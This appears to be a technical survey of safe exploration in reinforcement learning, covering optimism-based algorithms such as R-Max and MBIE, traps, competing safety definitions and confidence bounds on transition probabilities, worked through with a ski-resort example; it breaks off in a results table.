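# The statistical and computational difficulties of safe exploration in unknown stochastic environments

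## Exploration when some mistakes are permanent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent (a program or machine that chooses actions) can learn to act well from the results of its actions. An agent that does not know how its environment responds has to try things to find out. Safe exploration is the problem of doing this when some mistakes are permanent, whereas most of the theory assumes that an agent loses only some time or reward after a bad try and can then carry on. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. The theory of safe exploration covers what an agent can learn in such an environment, how certain it can be, and how much computation it needs to choose its next action.

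### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state-action pair, a reward and a probability distribution over next states. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Suppose a skier at an unfamiliar resort can be in one of three states: the summit, the base or a side valley. A lift goes from the base back to the summit, and riding it earns nothing. From the summit, the skier can take a groomed run, which earns half a point of enjoyment and always ends at the base, or an unmarked run, which earns a full point. The unmarked run's transition is stochastic (random). It ends at the base nine times in ten and in the valley one time in ten. The valley has no lift, so a skier who ends up there stays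 there and earns nothing more.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always take the groomed run". The value of a policy in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Because that total may run on forever, theorists usually discount it: they multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that rewards much further off than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps hardly count. The best achievable value $V^*$ then satisfies the Bellman equation,

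$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$.

Starting from the summit with $\gamma = 0.99$, always taking the groomed run is worth about 25.1 points, and always taking the unmarked run is worth about 8.5, because the skier eventually gets stranded in the valley. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the unmarked run is better (3.7 points against 2.6 for the groomed run), because being stranded twenty steps later carries little weight. In both cases, someone who knows the probabilities can work out the best policy on paper.

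Suppose the skier must learn the odds from experience, and ten trips down the unmarked run have all ended at the base. The chance of ending in the valley may be zero, but it could also be one in ten, since ten clean trips in a row would then happen about 35% of the time. Statistical confidence bounds identify which probabilities the data have ruled out, and the transition models that remain form the model set. (*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of planning with such sets, calls them *uncertainty sets* or *ambiguity sets*.) At $\gamma = 0.99$ the unmarked run is the better choice only if the chance of ending in the valley is below about 2%, and ten clean trips are far too few to show that.

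### Optimism

An agent has to act while many models of its environment are still possible. The usual advice is optimism, which *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes as having high expectations for what one does not yet know. An optimistic agent plans as if the most favorable of the possible models were the true one.

In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) start their agent with a deliberately wrong model. It contains the real states and a fictitious one, where every step yields the maximum reward $R_{max}$. Initially, every action in every real state also yields $R_{max}$ and leads to the fictitious state with certainty. The agent computes the best plan in this model and carries it out. Once it has tried a state-action pair often enough, the observed frequencies replace the model's initial assumptions for that pair, and the agent plans again.

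This works because of Brafman and Tennenholtz's implicit explore or exploit lemma. Over a stretch of $T$ steps, where $T$ is roughly the time a good policy needs to show its average reward, either the agent's expected average reward comes within $\alpha$ of the best attainable, or the agent has a probability of at least $\alpha/R_{max}$ of trying a pair it does not yet know. A plan that is optimal in the fictitious model has a value there at least as high as the true optimum, and the fictitious model differs from the real one only on unknown pairs. So if the agent earns much less than the plan's value in the fictitious model, it must have had a fair chance of reaching an unknown pair. Because the number of such pairs is limited, the poor stretches run out after a number of steps that is polynomial, not exponential, in the size of the problem.

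Model-based interval estimation (MBIE), analysed in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008), puts a confidence interval around the average reward of each state-action pair and another around its next-state distribution. The agent then follows the policy that is best in the most favourable model within those intervals. This adds a second maximisation to the Bellman equation, over every $T$ the intervals allow. An untried pair gets the highest possible value, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. MBIE explores less than R-Max, which tries everything within reach, because it can leave an action alone once that action is a poor choice even in the most favourable model within the intervals.

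For the skier with ten clean trips, the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data gives the valley a probability of zero, so MBIE's plan includes no penalty for taking the unmarked run. R-Max takes the run simply because it is still unfamiliar. Both methods favor unfamiliar transitions, and Moldovan and Abbeel describe most exploration algorithms in the same way, as ordinary planning with a bonus added to the reward of any transition that the agent does not know well.

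### Traps

Seeking out the unknown is a sensible rule if the agent can always get back. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The definition can require either a positive probability of arriving or certainty. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) proves that the two versions are equivalent, because in a finite environment an agent that keeps trying eventually arrives.

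The word "ergodic" has a less settled meaning. Moldovan and Abbeel use it for much the same property, and informally describe an ergodic environment as one in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss a stricter condition, which requires every state to be reachable from every other whichever fixed policy the agent follows. The ski resort meets neither condition because its valley is a trap, meaning a state or group of states from which no policy returns to the rest of the environment.

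At the resort, R-Max would keep taking the unmarked run until it had the number of samples its proof requires, which grows with the cube of the product of the number of states and the horizon. For three states and rewards between 0 and 1, that is more than 1,700 trips, even at the shortest horizon and the loosest useful error bound. If each trip carries a one in ten chance of an irreversible accident, the skier has less than a 1% chance of getting through the first 44.

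The R-Max theorem still holds for this skier, but its guarantee is useless. Brafman and Tennenholtz measure a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. At the resort, that state is the valley, where every policy earns zero, so zero is the best possible score on this measure and a skier stranded in the valley achieves it. Kearns and Singh (2002), whose E3 algorithm was the forerunner of R-Max, use the same measure in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* when they extend their undiscounted result to environments where the long-run return depends on the starting state.

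Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this choice well. If the very first state has one right action and every other action leads permanently somewhere poor, a learner without prior knowledge has no basis for choosing the right one. Even if it does choose that action, it cannot conclude that the action is good without trying the others and comparing. An agent can learn only about states that it can visit many times. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore describe their results as primarily interesting where every state stays reachable.

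Discounting also leads to a weaker goal. Early rewards weigh the most, so an agent can never make up for what Kearns and Singh call its "youthful mistakes". They therefore ask only that the agent end up with a policy that is near-optimal from the state it is then in. Strehl and Littman use a later criterion of the same kind, due to Sham Kakade, which they call PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" for MDPs). It counts the time steps at which the agent's policy falls more than $\epsilon$ short of the best possible *from its current state*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that count must stay below a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. E3, R-Max and MBIE all meet this standard; Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, analyse the first two in a common framework.

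Falling into a trap adds very little to this count. The trip down the unmarked run may count as a mistake, but afterwards the stranded skier can do nothing better than wait in the valley, so every later step is optimal. Strehl and Littman acknowledge the underlying problem with an extreme case in which the first action sends the agent into one of two disconnected worlds, one rich and one poor. It would be unfair to blame a learner for an arbitrary first choice. An earlier analysis by Claude-Nicolas Fiechter avoided the difficulty by letting the agent reset to a fixed starting state, which assumes that there are no traps.

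PAC-MDP is a reasonable measure of how fast an agent learns, but it gives the owner of a helicopter almost no assurance that the agent won't crash it. Dropping the ergodicity assumption doesn't help by itself. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* drops both that and the Markov assumption, but it guarantees only that the agent will *eventually* act optimally, so the agent could still cause a disaster before then.

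Roderick and colleagues measured how often standard methods enter unsafe states. They built two small simulated worlds, a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and a platform game with edges to fall off, and ran each method five times. R-Max entered an average of 5,016 unsafe states in the grid and 542 in the game. MBIE, which explores more narrowly, entered 85 and 83. A third method, which acts greedily except for occasional random moves, entered 915 and 768. The experimenters had helped all three methods by telling them which actions resemble one another. Such counts are possible only because a simulated agent can continue after a fall. These are toy environments and the exact figures mean little outside them, but 83 crashes would be unacceptable under any parameter settings.

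Avoiding every unfamiliar action does not solve the problem. A skier who refuses every unfamiliar run is never stranded, but if the unmarked run is harmless, the skier gives up half the available enjoyment forever and never finds out. To do better, the agent needs some way to learn about the risky action without trying it.

### Two kinds of difficulty

Safe exploration poses two separate difficulties, one statistical and one computational. The statistical difficulty is determining how much evidence the skier needs before the unmarked run counts as safe enough, and whether the skier can collect that evidence without first taking the risk. Ordinary exploration theory deals only with how much evidence is needed. The computational difficulty is that the agent must find a plan using whatever evidence it has, and the search may take far longer than the agent can wait.

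The theory has treated statistical and computational difficulties separately from early on. Kearns and Singh bound the number of actions and the computing time separately, and Strehl and Littman's definition of PAC-MDP requires both the number of mistakes and the computation per step to be polynomial. An algorithm can do well on one and badly on the other. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) point out that R-Max and MBIE use experience efficiently but are too slow for large problems because they repeatedly solve their internal model. They propose a form of incremental planning that needs less computation and weakens the guarantees only slightly. The ski resort is the opposite case, since planning there takes a few lines of arithmetic and the difficulty is entirely statistical.

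Safety requirements can make planning much harder computationally. An optimistic agent needs a plan that works in one favourable model, while a cautious agent needs a single plan that works across the models it still considers possible. Finding such a plan is harder when the unknowns are linked, for example when the state of one slope is evidence about another. Moldovan and Abbeel represent the agent's belief as a probability distribution over possible models, and they allow these links to take any form. They prove that deciding whether any policy keeps the required chance of getting home is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* reports that worst-case planning is also NP-hard when the possibilities for different state-action pairs are not independent.

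Randomness makes both difficulties worse. If the unmarked run always ended in the same place, one trip would show where it leads, though there might be no way back. If the outcome is random, the run could still end in the valley even after a hundred safe trips. Randomness also makes it harder to check a way home. In a deterministic environment, the agent can check a single chain of states, but in a random one, as Roderick and colleagues stress, it must know every state that each step could lead to and have a safe way to continue from all of them.

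## What it means for an exploring agent to be safe

To show that an exploring agent is safe, its designer must first decide what harm it has to avoid, for how long, and with what probability. Researchers use at least four standards, and a plan that meets one can fail another badly.

### Four standards

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by whether the agent can get home. The agent follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ from a home state $s_0$ until a random recall time $T$, when, for example, a helicopter runs low on fuel. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is safe at level $p$ if

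$$\exists\, \pi_r \ \text{ such that } \ E_{\beta}\, E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[ E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}] \Big] \ \ge\ p .$$

Here $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent ever reaches home and 0 if it doesn't. The innermost expectation is therefore the probability of getting home from $S_T$, the state the agent is in when the recall comes, if $P$ is the true transition model. The middle expectation averages over the places where the outbound policy may have taken the agent, and the outer one averages over the agent's belief $\beta$ about which model is true. For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel give the recall the same probability, $1-\gamma$, at every step, but a fixed recall time works too. (They write $\delta$ for the safety level, a letter that most other authors use for a probability of failure.)

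Roderick and colleagues set a standard for the whole of an unlimited run, which they call Safe-PAC-MDP. They assume that the agent knows all rewards in advance and that a negative reward marks an action as dangerous. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent must never take a dangerous action. It must also learn to act well by the PAC-MDP criterion, except that the benchmark is the best safe policy and the polynomial may depend on a few more properties of the environment. (The published definition has an inequality the wrong way round and, read literally, limits the number of *good* steps.)

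The first requirement is not easy to meet even when the agent knows the rewards. A tightrope walker who loses balance may get a reward of zero at that moment and a negative reward only on hitting the ground. The agent has to avoid every action that may make danger unavoidable, and which actions those are depends on transition probabilities it does not know.

A simpler standard limits the risk of each step separately, so that whatever the agent does next is safe with probability at least $1-\eta$. The last of the four belongs to the constrained MDP, where each state-action pair has a cost $c(s,a)$ and the policy must keep the expected total below a limit $d$:

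$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

Suppose the skier knows that one in ten trips down the unmarked run ends in the valley. Getting stranded there counts as dangerous and has a cost of 1. One plan is to take the unmarked run once and the groomed run every time after that. Another is to take the unmarked run every time.

| Quantity that the standard limits | Unmarked once ($\gamma=0.99$) | Unmarked always ($\gamma=0.99$) | Unmarked always ($\gamma=0.9$) |
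|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting home when recalled | 90% | 16% | 67% |
| Chance of ever getting stranded | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest risk on any single step | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected discounted cost | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

Both plans have the same per-step risk, although one is certain to end in the valley. The chance of getting home depends heavily on $\gamma$, because the recall comes after 99 steps on average when $\gamma = 0.99$ and after 9 when $\gamma = 0.9$. An early recall often comes before the accident. Anyone using this standard therefore has to choose a realistic recall time as well as a safety level.

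The return standard also allows any harm that leaves the agent able to get home. A self-driving car that injures a pedestrian and then drives back to its garage meets this standard. To rule out such harm, the designer has to add a separate constraint, which Moldovan and Abbeel's framework supports. The framework can also require the agent to get home within a fixed number of steps, since a return that is only certain to happen eventually may come too late to be useful.

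The probabilities in the first two standards mean different things. Suppose the skier is 95% sure that a run is harmless and believes that otherwise it always ends in the valley. A single trip is then safe at level 0.95, even though the outcome of the run isn't random. If the skier misjudged the 95%, the safety level is wrong too. The Safe-PAC-MDP guarantee doesn't depend on a belief. It has to hold in every environment that satisfies its assumptions, and $\delta$ allows for the chance that the samples mislead the agent.

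### Small risks and average costs

An agent that runs a 0.1% risk at every step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. A fixed per-step limit permits this kind of constant risk, which makes failure certain if the agent runs indefinitely. But the actual risks may be smaller than the limit or may shrink over time, so Roderick and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they warn that an agent with only a per-step guarantee will, with probability 1, take a dangerous action if the run is long enough. An agent can keep its total risk to at most $\delta$, however long it continues, by allowing itself a risk of $\delta/2$ on the first step, $\delta/4$ on the second, $\delta/8$ on the third and so on.

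Roderick and colleagues' algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), limits the total risk in another way. The agent stops updating its statistics for a state-action pair after $m$ visits, so it computes only a finite number of confidence intervals. Each may fail with probability $\delta/(2|S||A|m)$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, so the probability that any of them fails is at most $\delta/2$. If all the intervals hold, the agent runs no risk on any step, so running for longer does not increase the total risk.

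A limit on expected cost has a different weakness. It treats rare disasters and frequent minor damage as equivalent when their expected costs are equal. If a crash costs 100, a scrape of the landing gear costs 1, and the limit is 1, a helicopter may either take a 1% chance of crashing on its first flight or scrape its landing gear once. Both policies meet the limit exactly, so a designer who cares far more about the crash has to set the costs to reflect that.

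Discounting weakens the limit further, because a late disaster adds almost nothing to the expected cost. In the table, always taking the unmarked run has an expected cost of 0.37 when $\gamma = 0.9$. This plan meets a limit of 0.4, although it is certain to strand the skier eventually.

Part of the problem disappears if the first dangerous action has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0 and there is no discounting, because the expected total cost is then the probability of ever taking a dangerous action. For a fixed policy, limiting this cost to $\delta$ has the same effect as the safety requirement in Safe-PAC-MDP. But an agent that is still learning does not follow a fixed policy, and Roderick and colleagues object that constrained-MDP methods guarantee safety only once the final policy is in use. They also note, citing earlier work, that the best policy may have to choose its actions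 at random and that the constraints may hold only for some of the states.

### Safe policies and safe sets

Safety cannot always be defined by a list of unsafe states and actions for the agent to avoid. Earlier work on linear systems with bounded disturbances used safe regions in this way, but Moldovan and Abbeel give a counter-example with four states, S, B, F and E, where S is home and E is a trap.

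From S, action *a* leads to B. The agent then has three options:

- Action *b* leads back to S.
- Action *a* leads to F with probability 0.8 and to the trap with probability 0.2. From F, the agent can return to S.
- Action *c* leaves the agent in B with probability 0.9 and leads to the trap with probability 0.1.

One policy, which is safe at level 0.8, goes to B, takes the risky action *a* once, returns home through F, and then moves only between S and B. Another goes to B and repeats *c* forever, which ends in the trap with probability 1. Both policies start by taking *a* in S, and both visit B. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that neither the state-action pair (S, *a*) nor the state B is safe or unsafe in itself. Safety depends on how often the agent does something, so it is a property of policies.

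Roderick and colleagues define safety through sets of state-action pairs. They call a set $Z$ *closed* if, for every pair $(s,a)$ in $Z$ and every next state $s'$ with $T(s,a,s')>0$, $Z$ also contains a pair $(s',a')$ for some action $a'$. An agent that starts in a closed set can therefore always choose its next action from the set. A *safe set* is a closed set in which no pair has a negative reward.

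In the four-state example, taking *a* in S and *b* in B forms a closed set, and an agent can move between the two states forever without risk. If the trap counts as dangerous, no safe set contains action *a* or *c* in B, because each can lead there. The pair Moldovan and Abbeel could not classify is therefore safe in Roderick and colleagues' sense, which requires only that the agent have *some* safe way to continue. The policy that repeats *c* makes its unsafe choice one step later, when it picks an action outside the set.

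This strictness rules out the policy that takes the risky action once. That policy gets the agent home with probability 80%, but a second attempt would reduce this to 64%, and a third to 51%. A list of permitted actions cannot allow an action once and then forbid it, so it works only if every permitted action can be repeated without risk. The counter-example shows that sets of this kind cannot express a safety level below 1. It is not an objection to using them to guarantee safety with certainty.

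Moldovan and Abbeel consider a guarantee of safety with certainty too restrictive for most environments, because there is typically some very small chance of a run of bad luck that breaks the system. If every maneuver carries a one in a billion chance of a crash, a helicopter has no safe set in which it can fly. The designer then has to treat the smallest risks as zero in the model, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that simplification.

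For an unlimited run, though, closed sets are hard to avoid. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, study finite environments with known probabilities. For each confidence level $\alpha$, they look for the states from which some policy keeps the agent within given constraints forever with probability at least $\alpha$. They prove that the agent eventually either breaks a constraint or reaches a state from which some policy keeps it safe forever with certainty.

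A 0.8 chance of lasting safety is therefore a 0.8 chance of reaching a region where the agent can be perfectly safe. For instance, the first policy in the four-state example gambles once and then settles into the closed set formed by S and B. Judging whole policies allows a limited number of such gambles, whereas Roderick and colleagues require the agent to start in a safe set and never gamble.

### One way home for all possible models

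The return condition requires a single return policy that works well enough across the agent's whole belief. It may seem enough to ask instead that a way home probably exists:

$$E_{\beta}\, \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \exists\, \pi_r : E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\big] = 1 \Big\} \ \ge\ p .$$

Unlike the original, this formula puts "there exists" inside the average over models, so each model may have its own return policy. A model also counts only if that policy is certain to bring the agent home, whereas the original condition averages the chances of getting home. Moldovan and Abbeel's second counter-example shows why the new condition is not enough. An agent can go from S to a fork at B. There are two equally likely models, and the way home leads through U in one and through L in the other. The example works only if the agent cannot recover from a wrong turn.

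Each model has a route that is certain to lead home, so the new condition holds even for $p = 1$. But the agent at the fork does not know which model is true, and either turn gets it home with probability 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore keep the original condition, even though deciding whether any policy satisfies it is NP-hard in general.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) defines safe sets for an agent with an uncertain model. The environment is deterministic, and the agent has a list of the next states that are still possible for each state-action pair. A set of pairs is a *feasible zone* if all its states satisfy the constraints and every possible next state is also paired with some action in the set. The definition ignores how likely each next state is, because strict safety requires all of them to be safe.

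At the fork, this rule is applied backward from the trap. The next move from U might end in the trap, so it cannot belong to the zone. That leaves U with no permitted action, so the turn towards U is excluded too. The same reasoning excludes the turn towards L. B then has no permitted action either, so the agent may not go there. It has to stay at S until it has evidence about the two roads. ASE is equally cautious about return paths in stochastic environments.

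Another shortcut is to average the possible models into one and check safety there. A variant of Moldovan and Abbeel's third counter-example, with three states and a single action, shows why this fails. In the first model, A leads to B, B leads to itself, and C leads to A. In the second, A leads to C, C leads to itself, and B leads to A. Each model has probability 0.5. An agent that leaves A never returns in either model, because it gets stuck in B in the first and in C in the second.

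In the average model, A leads to B or C with equal probability, and from either one the agent returns to A half of the time. The chance that it is still away after $k$ attempts is $0.5^k$, so it is certain to return eventually. But the average model treats the uncertainty as new randomness at every step, when the agent is actually uncertain about which fixed environment it is in, so trying again can overcome bad luck but not a wrong model.

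The mistake also matters in less artificial settings. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, where it could descend slopes that were too steep to climb back up. An explorer without any safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater. One that applied a safety level of 0.98 to the average model did as badly, while one that used their method explored more ground. This is only one simulated landscape, but the comparison is useful because both safety-constrained explorers had the same required level.

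### Safe islands

An agent can obey every rule about danger and still safely enter a region it cannot safely leave, which Roderick and colleagues call a *safe island*. Suppose a skier stranded in the valley comes to no harm. Waiting there has a reward of zero, so it isn't dangerous by their definition, and the valley belongs to a safe set.

A safe island is *true* if it has no safe way out, and *false* if it has one that the agent has not yet confirmed is safe. The valley would be a false island if a safe footpath led from it back to the base but the skier had no evidence about the path's condition.

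An agent that enters a true island can still satisfy the PAC-MDP criterion, because a stranded agent is measured only against what it can still achieve. In a valley with a good footpath, however, the best safe policy is to walk out and keep skiing. A cautious skier can confirm that the path is safe only from similar terrain within the valley, and a small valley may have none. Without that evidence the skier stays put, and may count as acting sub-optimally at every step from then on. An ordinary optimistic agent avoids this problem because it tries the path.

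So Safe-PAC-MDP needs a way back mainly for the sake of learning, whereas for Moldovan and Abbeel the ability to return is what safety means. Roderick and colleagues give the agent an initial safe set $Z_0$, which they require to be *communicating* in the same sense as a whole MDP, with the added condition that the agent never has to leave the set on the way. At the resort, the groomed run and the lift form such a set. They then define $Z_{\text{safe}}$ as all pairs $(s,a)$ from which some return policy satisfies

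$$P\big[\, \exists t \ge 0: (s_t,a_t) \in Z_0 \ \text{ and } \ \forall t,\ R(s_t,a_t) \ge 0 \,\big] = 1 .$$

$Z_{\text{safe}}$ is also assumed to be communicating. The agent can already return to $Z_0$ from every state-action pair in $Z_{\text{safe}}$, so this assumption adds only that the agent can reach every such pair from $Z_0$.

To be useful for learning, travel within these sets must not take too long. An agent that gathers evidence in one place and needs it in another may have to make the trip many times. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that it can get from any state of a communicating set to any other, with probability at least one half, in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. This fails if each step is more likely to carry the agent backward than forward, since the time then grows exponentially with the distance. (They claim the same for even odds, but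 a random walk with even odds needs only about the square of the distance.)

The best policy that stays within $Z_{\text{safe}}$ is the *safe-optimal policy*, and it replaces the ordinary optimal policy as the benchmark for learning:

$$\pi^*_{\text{safe}} \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi(Z_{\text{safe}})} E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, \pi, s_0 = s_{\text{init}}\Big],$$

where $\Pi(Z_{\text{safe}})$ contains the policies that choose only from the set. Without this change, the agent would have to compete with policies that take risks it must refuse.

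This definition also excludes true islands, although entering them does not violate the guarantee. If the benchmark policy could move to a true island and earn more there, the agent would have to find such islands to match it. Before entering one, the agent would have to rule out a false island by checking every possible way out and establishing that none was safe. Roderick and colleagues accept that a fairly exhaustive algorithm could do this in theory, but they expect it to be impractical in many settings.

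Excluding true islands can mean giving up a lot of reward. With a comfortable valley and $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the unmarked run is worth 3.7 points, but the run lies outside $Z_{\text{safe}}$ because the agent fails to return from one trip in ten. The safe-optimal policy takes the groomed run, which is worth 2.6 points. A one-way lift to a much better resort would also be off limits, and an agent could satisfy Safe-PAC-MDP without ever using it. This restriction is reasonable when being unable to return usually means a wreck, but a poor fit when the task requires a permanent move.

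Work that does not aim for a near-optimal policy also commonly requires that the agent be able to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), by Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause, lets the agent add a state to its safe set only if the state clears a safety threshold and the agent can get back from it to states it had already accepted. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never accepts a state that is unsafe or has no way back. Yang and colleagues do not need this requirement because they assume that the experimenter can start the agent in any state, which is easy in a simulator but not with a helicopter in flight. Their largest feasible zone may consist of several separate regions, and an agent that explores outward from one of them will probably never reach the others unless someone restarts it there.

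## What samples can establish about transition probabilities

Closed sets, safe sets and return policies all depend on transition probabilities that the agent does not know but can estimate by counting. If it has tried a state-action pair $n$ times and reached state $s'$ on $k$ of those tries, its estimate of $T(s,a,s')$ is $k/n$. A confidence bound limits how far the true probability can be from this estimate, except with a small failure probability.

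### The L1 bound

MBIE and ASE bound the error for all next states together. They use the L1 distance between two distributions, which is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2, the maximum, for distributions that have no outcome in common. For each state-action pair, the agent considers a distribution possible if its L1 distance from the observed frequencies is at most the confidence radius

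$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{2^{|S|}-2}{\delta_T}} .$$

Here $n$ is again the number of times the agent has tried the pair, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $\delta_T$ is the probability that the true distribution lies outside the radius. (Roderick and colleagues describe $\delta_T$ as the probability that the bound holds, which is a slip.)

The formula goes back to a 2003 report by Tsachy Weissman and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the estimated probability of any set of next states. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the average of independent samples, implies that the observed frequency of a given set exceeds its true probability by $\epsilon/2$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. Only $2^{|S|}-2$ of the $2^{|S|}$ sets can have an error, because the empty set always has probability 0 and the full set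 always has probability 1. The union bound then limits the probability that at least one set has an error this large to $(2^{|S|}-2)e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta_T$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the radius.

Halving the radius takes four times as many samples. Reducing $\delta_T$ adds relatively few, because the number of samples depends only on its logarithm. The number of states matters more, since $\ln(2^{|S|}-2)$ is about $0.69\,|S|$. For a radius of 0.05 and $\delta_T = 10^{-6}$, the agent needs about 11,600 samples of a state-action pair if there are 2 states, 16,600 if there are 10, and 566,000 if there are 1,000. Most actions in a large environment lead to only a few states, and an agent that knew how many could use that number instead of $|S|$.

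Suppose the skier has made ten clean trips down the unmarked run. With three states and $\delta_T = 0.05$, the L1 bound has a radius of 0.98. Moving a probability $x$ from the base to the valley changes two entries by $x$ each, so the bound still allows the valley a probability of up to 0.49. Calculating the chance of ten clean trips directly gives a much tighter limit, because a valley probability of 26% or more would produce them less than 5% of the time. The unmarked run becomes the better choice when the valley's probability is below 2%. To show this with 95% confidence, the skier needs 149 clean trips by the direct calculation and about 6,000 by the L1 bound.

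### Bounds that hold at every moment

Each radius covers one state-action pair at one moment, but the agent relies on all its radii holding at once. ASE therefore applies the union bound to them too, setting $\delta_T = \delta/(2|S||A|m)$, where $m$ is the number of updates per pair. With 10 states, 4 actions and a million updates per pair, there are 40 million radii, and for $\delta = 0.05$ each may fail with a probability of only about $6 \times 10^{-10}$. Even so, shrinking a radius to a given size takes less than three times as many samples as with $\delta_T = 0.05$.

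The agent needs a confidence bound that holds after every update simultaneously, because its data influence when it stops collecting them. Suppose the outcomes of all of a skier's future trips down an unmarked run are already on a list, and the skier reads one line per trip. The skier's choices determine how far down the list they read, but not what it contains, so a bound that holds after every line simultaneously also holds wherever they stop. If the bound instead has a 95% chance of holding after each line taken separately, a skier who stops when the results look good may well stop at a line where it fails.

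*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that estimate, from simulated runs, the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal. It considers confidence intervals that contain the observed frequency and whose greatest width shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error. This is the best possible rate when the sample size is fixed in advance. The paper proves that for some transition probability, and every small enough $\delta$, the chance that these intervals contain the true probability at every sample size is zero. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of the observed frequency repeatedly reaches sizes proportional to $\sqrt{(\ln \ln n)/n}$, which eventually exceed any fixed multiple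 of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

These excursions grow so slowly that, for a fair coin and a Hoeffding interval with $\delta = 0.05$, they overtake the interval only after roughly $10^{17}$ tosses. This failure is certain, but it has no practical importance. A more realistic worry is that a procedure fails moderately more often than it should. Kueffner and colleagues cite an earlier analysis showing that this happens, for some parameters, when a procedure stops once its interval is narrow enough. But Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that they could not find a case where existing programs based on it fail reliably.

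The proofs are another matter. Kueffner and colleagues list six earlier works that spend the whole failure probability again at every round of inference, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. The exception is Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, who allow $\delta/2$ for the first round, $\delta/4$ for the second and so on. (According to Kueffner and colleagues, a bug in the original program kept it from dividing the probability properly.)

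Halving the failure probability at each check can keep the intervals from shrinking to zero. If the agent checks its estimates after every 100 samples, $\ln(1/\delta)$ grows as fast as the number of samples, and the Hoeffding interval never becomes narrower than ±0.059. Ashok and colleagues' scheme can avoid this by spacing the rounds increasingly far apart. The agent can also make the failure probability allowed at the $i$-th check proportional to $1/i^2$. The intervals then always shrink to zero, even with a check after every sample.

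A *confidence sequence*, which Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967, is a series of intervals that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all contain the true value, however long the series runs. The skier can build one by imagining a gambler who starts with a fortune of 1 and bets on each trip at odds that would be fair if the valley's probability were $q$. If $q$ is right, the fortune stays at 1 on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The skier can therefore reject $q$ as soon as the fortune reaches $1/\delta$.

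In one version, the gambler starts with no preference among the possible probabilities and learns from each trip. After $n$ clean trips the fortune is then

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)(1-q)^n} .$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, ten clean trips rule out valley probabilities above about 42%, and the skier needs 451 clean trips to bring that bound below 2%. If the skier had committed in advance to a single test after 149 trips, 149 clean trips would have been enough. The other 302 are needed because the skier can check the bound after every trip and stop at any time for any reason.

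Kueffner and colleagues' most successful method applies the same idea to the whole next-state distribution. The agent rejects entire distributions rather than single probabilities, then uses the remaining ones to bound the expected value of the next state. In tests on single distributions with 100,000 samples, this method was always among the best. It was sometimes more precise than intervals that use the entire failure probability at one moment, because it doesn't need to bound each outcome separately.

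The main experiment covered 320 combinations of a benchmark and a method, with the results averaged over ten runs. For each benchmark, Kueffner and colleagues compared the number of samples a method needed with the number the best method needed, and then took the geometric mean of these ratios. Four of the twenty methods show where the gains came from:

| Method | Samples relative to the best method |
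|---|---|
| Ashok and colleagues' method, reimplemented | 50 |
| Inference in rounds, Hoeffding intervals, failure probability halved each round | 22 |
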